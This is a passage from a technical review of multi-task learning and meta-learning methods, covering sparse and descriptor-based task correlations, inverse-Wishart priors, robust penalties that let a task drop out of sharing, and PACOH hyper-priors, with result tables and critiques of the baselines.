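Archambeau and colleagues' tests on real data show why baselines should be checked carefully. On a set of labelled photographs, a pooled model classified 78.6% of cases correctly and separate models 73.6%, but the pooled model had the lower AUC, at 0.54 against 0.62. Their own method reached 89% and 0.92, although they took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. On a second dataset, of yeast genes, the baselines were close to random guessing, with 50% accuracy and an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51, while the new method reached 80% and 0.83. This gap is so large that differences in setup may account for much of it.

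Sparsity sets small correlations to exactly zero. It suits problems where most pairs of tasks are unrelated, and dropping weak correlations loses little because they barely improve predictions. However, we can't just delete the small entries of an estimated Omega, because the result may not be a valid correlation matrix. Suppose task 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with both task 2 and task 3, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. This matrix is valid, but replacing the 0.4 with zero makes it invalid, because two tasks that both resemble task 1 so closely can't be unrelated. A sparse method has to choose the zeros and the other entries together, as Jin and colleagues do for C.

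Task descriptors reduce the number of unknowns further. The model computes each correlation from facts about the two tasks, such as the type of school, and learns only how much each fact matters. It can therefore compute a new task's correlations before there is any data for that task. This assumes that tasks with similar descriptions have similar solutions. Descriptors did better than any free-form Omega on the schools, but a separate model worked better for one of the computer programs.

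### Averaging over Omega

An inverse-Wishart prior is a probability distribution over covariance matrices. It has a matrix Ψ, which sets the relations we expect before seeing the data, and a number ν, which sets how strongly we expect them. If we knew the task weights W exactly, the average Omega after seeing them would be proportional to

Ψ + WᵀW.

The prior therefore works like extra rows in the table of weights. Suppose two tasks have 20 known weights each, with variance 1 and an estimated correlation of 0.5. If Ψ is 20 times the identity matrix, the average Omega has a correlation of 0.25. With 1,000 weights per task and the same prior, the correlation would be 0.49, so the prior shrinks the correlation less as data accumulates. Averaging predictions over all plausible matrices, instead of using only the average one, also makes the error bars include the uncertainty about Omega.

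Zhang and Yeung (2010), in *Multi-Task Learning using Generalized t Process*, apply this prior to the multi-task Gaussian process of Bonilla and colleagues. Integrating out Omega exactly is difficult with noisy data, so they also give the noise a heavy-tailed distribution, which leads to a simple formula. Zhang's thesis reports these errors, as fractions of the variance in the outputs:

| Training data | Separate Gaussian processes | Multi-task Gaussian process | Multi-task t process |
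|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, 10% of students | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Schools, 30% of students | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Robot arm, 100 points per joint | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| Robot arm, 500 points per joint | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Averaging over Omega probably isn't the reason for these large improvements. In the thesis, the predicted values are those of a Gaussian process with Ψ in place of Omega. The outputs then scale all the error bars by one common factor, whereas in a full average over Omega they would also revise the correlation between two particular schools. The formula matches an average over only the overall scale of Omega, with the correlations fixed by Ψ.

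The thesis computes Ψ from the tasks' inputs. It compares the average input at each pair of schools, after a transformation, and treats schools with similar inputs as related. Since the inputs include characteristics of the school, this amounts to using task descriptors, which had already worked well on these data.

That explanation doesn't extend to the robot arm. The inputs for all seven joints describe the same movements, so their averages differ only by chance and can't be used to infer how the torques are related. The robot arm result may instead be due to poor baselines, since the separate Gaussian processes had the same error with 500 points as with 100, which suggests that their fits had failed. The published method is also puzzling because it centres Ψ so that each row sums to zero, which forces the tasks' functions to sum to zero too. Taken literally, such a model can't represent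 a pattern that all schools share.

A fairer test of the inverse-Wishart prior would keep Ψ and the noise model the same and compare using the single best Omega with averaging over possible Omegas. Averaging takes much more computation because it usually requires sampling many matrices or approximating their distribution.

### Letting a task drop out

Some penalties can switch off sharing for a task. The model of Kontar and colleagues stops sharing between two tasks by setting the strength of the function that connects them to exactly zero. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) proposes a method for any number of tasks that limits how far sharing can move each task's estimates.

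In the simplest case, each task is to estimate one average. If x̄ₜ is the average of task t's own data, the method chooses the estimates θₜ and a common centre θ to minimise

Σₜ [½(θₜ − x̄ₜ)² + λ|θₜ − θ|].

The second term uses the distance to the centre, whereas ridge-type penalties use the squared distance. A squared penalty pulls hardest on the tasks furthest away, which are the least likely to belong with the rest. With the unsquared distance, the pull has a fixed limit. For example, with the centre at 0 and λ = 0.5, a task whose own average is 0.3 gets an estimate of exactly 0, the same as the centre, and a task with an average of 3 gets 2.5. A squared penalty that halves every distance would give 0.15 and 1.5.

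The limit also keeps a single extreme task from moving the centre far. Suppose nine tasks have averages of 0 and the tenth, because of a data error, has an average of 100. The ordinary mean is 10, but the method puts the centre at 0.06, because the tenth task has no more influence than a task just over 0.5 away.

The full version works with whole weight vectors and replaces the single centre with any assumed structure, such as clusters or a shared subspace. If the structure fits, the tasks follow it exactly. If it doesn't, each task stays near its separate solution. Duan and Wang recommend a λ proportional to √(p/nₜ) for a task with p weights and nₜ examples. This lets tasks with fewer examples move further from their separate solutions, so the limit for a task with 4 examples is five times as large as for one with 100.

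They prove an error bound for T tasks with n examples each. Suppose all but a fraction ε of the true averages lie within δ of some common value, and the noise variance is 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

1/(Tn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n.

With 100 tasks of 25 examples each, δ = 0.05 and ε = 5%, the bound's three terms add up to 0.005, while learning each task separately gives an error of 0.04. If the tasks have nothing in common, the bound is of the same order as the error of separate learning. The method adapts to both cases without being given δ or ε.

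The λ in the theorem is much larger than a practical choice would be. For the same 100 tasks, it is at least 4.4, so a task would have to be more than four noise standard deviations from the centre before the method gave it a value of its own, even though 25 examples determine its average to within about 0.2 standard deviations. Cross-validation would have to find a smaller value. The fallback to the separate solution is also only as good as the task's own data. It protects a task with 100 examples well, but with three examples the separate solution is itself poor.

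### Priors over priors

Meta-learning estimates a prior for new tasks from the training tasks, so the prior itself can overfit. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a hyper-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. It favours simple priors unless the training tasks provide enough evidence for a more complicated one.

For each candidate prior, the method calculates the marginal likelihood of every training task's data. With T tasks of n examples each and the usual settings, a candidate's final probability is proportional to

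(its probability under the hyper-prior) × exp(L/(n + 1)),

where L is the sum of the log marginal likelihoods over all the tasks. Ordinary Bayesian inference would use L without dividing it. Dividing by n + 1 means that each task counts about as much as a single example would. With 20 tasks of 50 examples, the evidence for a prior has the weight of roughly 20 examples and not 1,000.

The formula comes from a bound on the expected error on new tasks. The bound includes a penalty for moving away from the hyper-prior, and this penalty is inversely proportional to the number of tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues can't compute the distribution over priors exactly, so they approximate it with a small set of priors and average the predictions.

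Their experiments compare two methods that learn the mean and covariance functions of a Gaussian process from the training tasks. One maximises the marginal likelihood of those tasks with no hyper-prior, while the other, PACOH, uses a hyper-prior. The table gives both methods' errors on new tasks, alongside those of a Gaussian process that learns nothing from other tasks.

| Tasks | No meta-learning | Learned prior, no hyper-prior | PACOH |
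|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial functions | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Settings of a laser facility | 0.876 | 0.974 | 0.376 |
| Patients, coma score | 2.240 | 1.654 | 1.498 |
| Patients, red blood cells | 2.768 | 2.634 | 2.361 |
| Temperature sensors | 0.276 | 0.058 | 0.065 |

On the laser data, learning a prior without a hyper-prior was worse than learning no prior, while PACOH more than halved the error. PACOH had the lower error of the two methods on four of the five sets of tasks, though the difference on the artificial functions is within the variation between runs. Part of the benefit may come from averaging over several priors, since the method without a hyper-prior uses only one.

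Rothfuss and colleagues also compared errors on training tasks and new tasks as they added training tasks. Without the hyper-prior, the model did much better on training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 training tasks. Adding the hyper-prior nearly eliminated this gap. The same comparison can help detect overfitting in any meta-learning method, provided that training and new tasks have the same number of examples for adaptation.

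PACOH improved neural networks as well as Gaussian processes. On handwritten characters, with 30 tasks for training and 20 for testing, a neural network with PACOH classified 88.5% of the images correctly, compared with 79.5% for a network without meta-learning and 69.3% for MAML.

The bound assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks, so the hyper-prior guards against having too few training tasks but not against having ones that are unlike the new tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues partly tested this second problem in one experiment. They learned a prior from five variants of an immune-system molecule and used it to search for protein fragments that bind to a sixth, which they chose because it was genetically the least similar. The search was substantially more efficient with the learned prior than with a standard one. This result is encouraging because the prior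 helped on the hardest of the available tasks, but it covers only one held-out task from one family of molecules.
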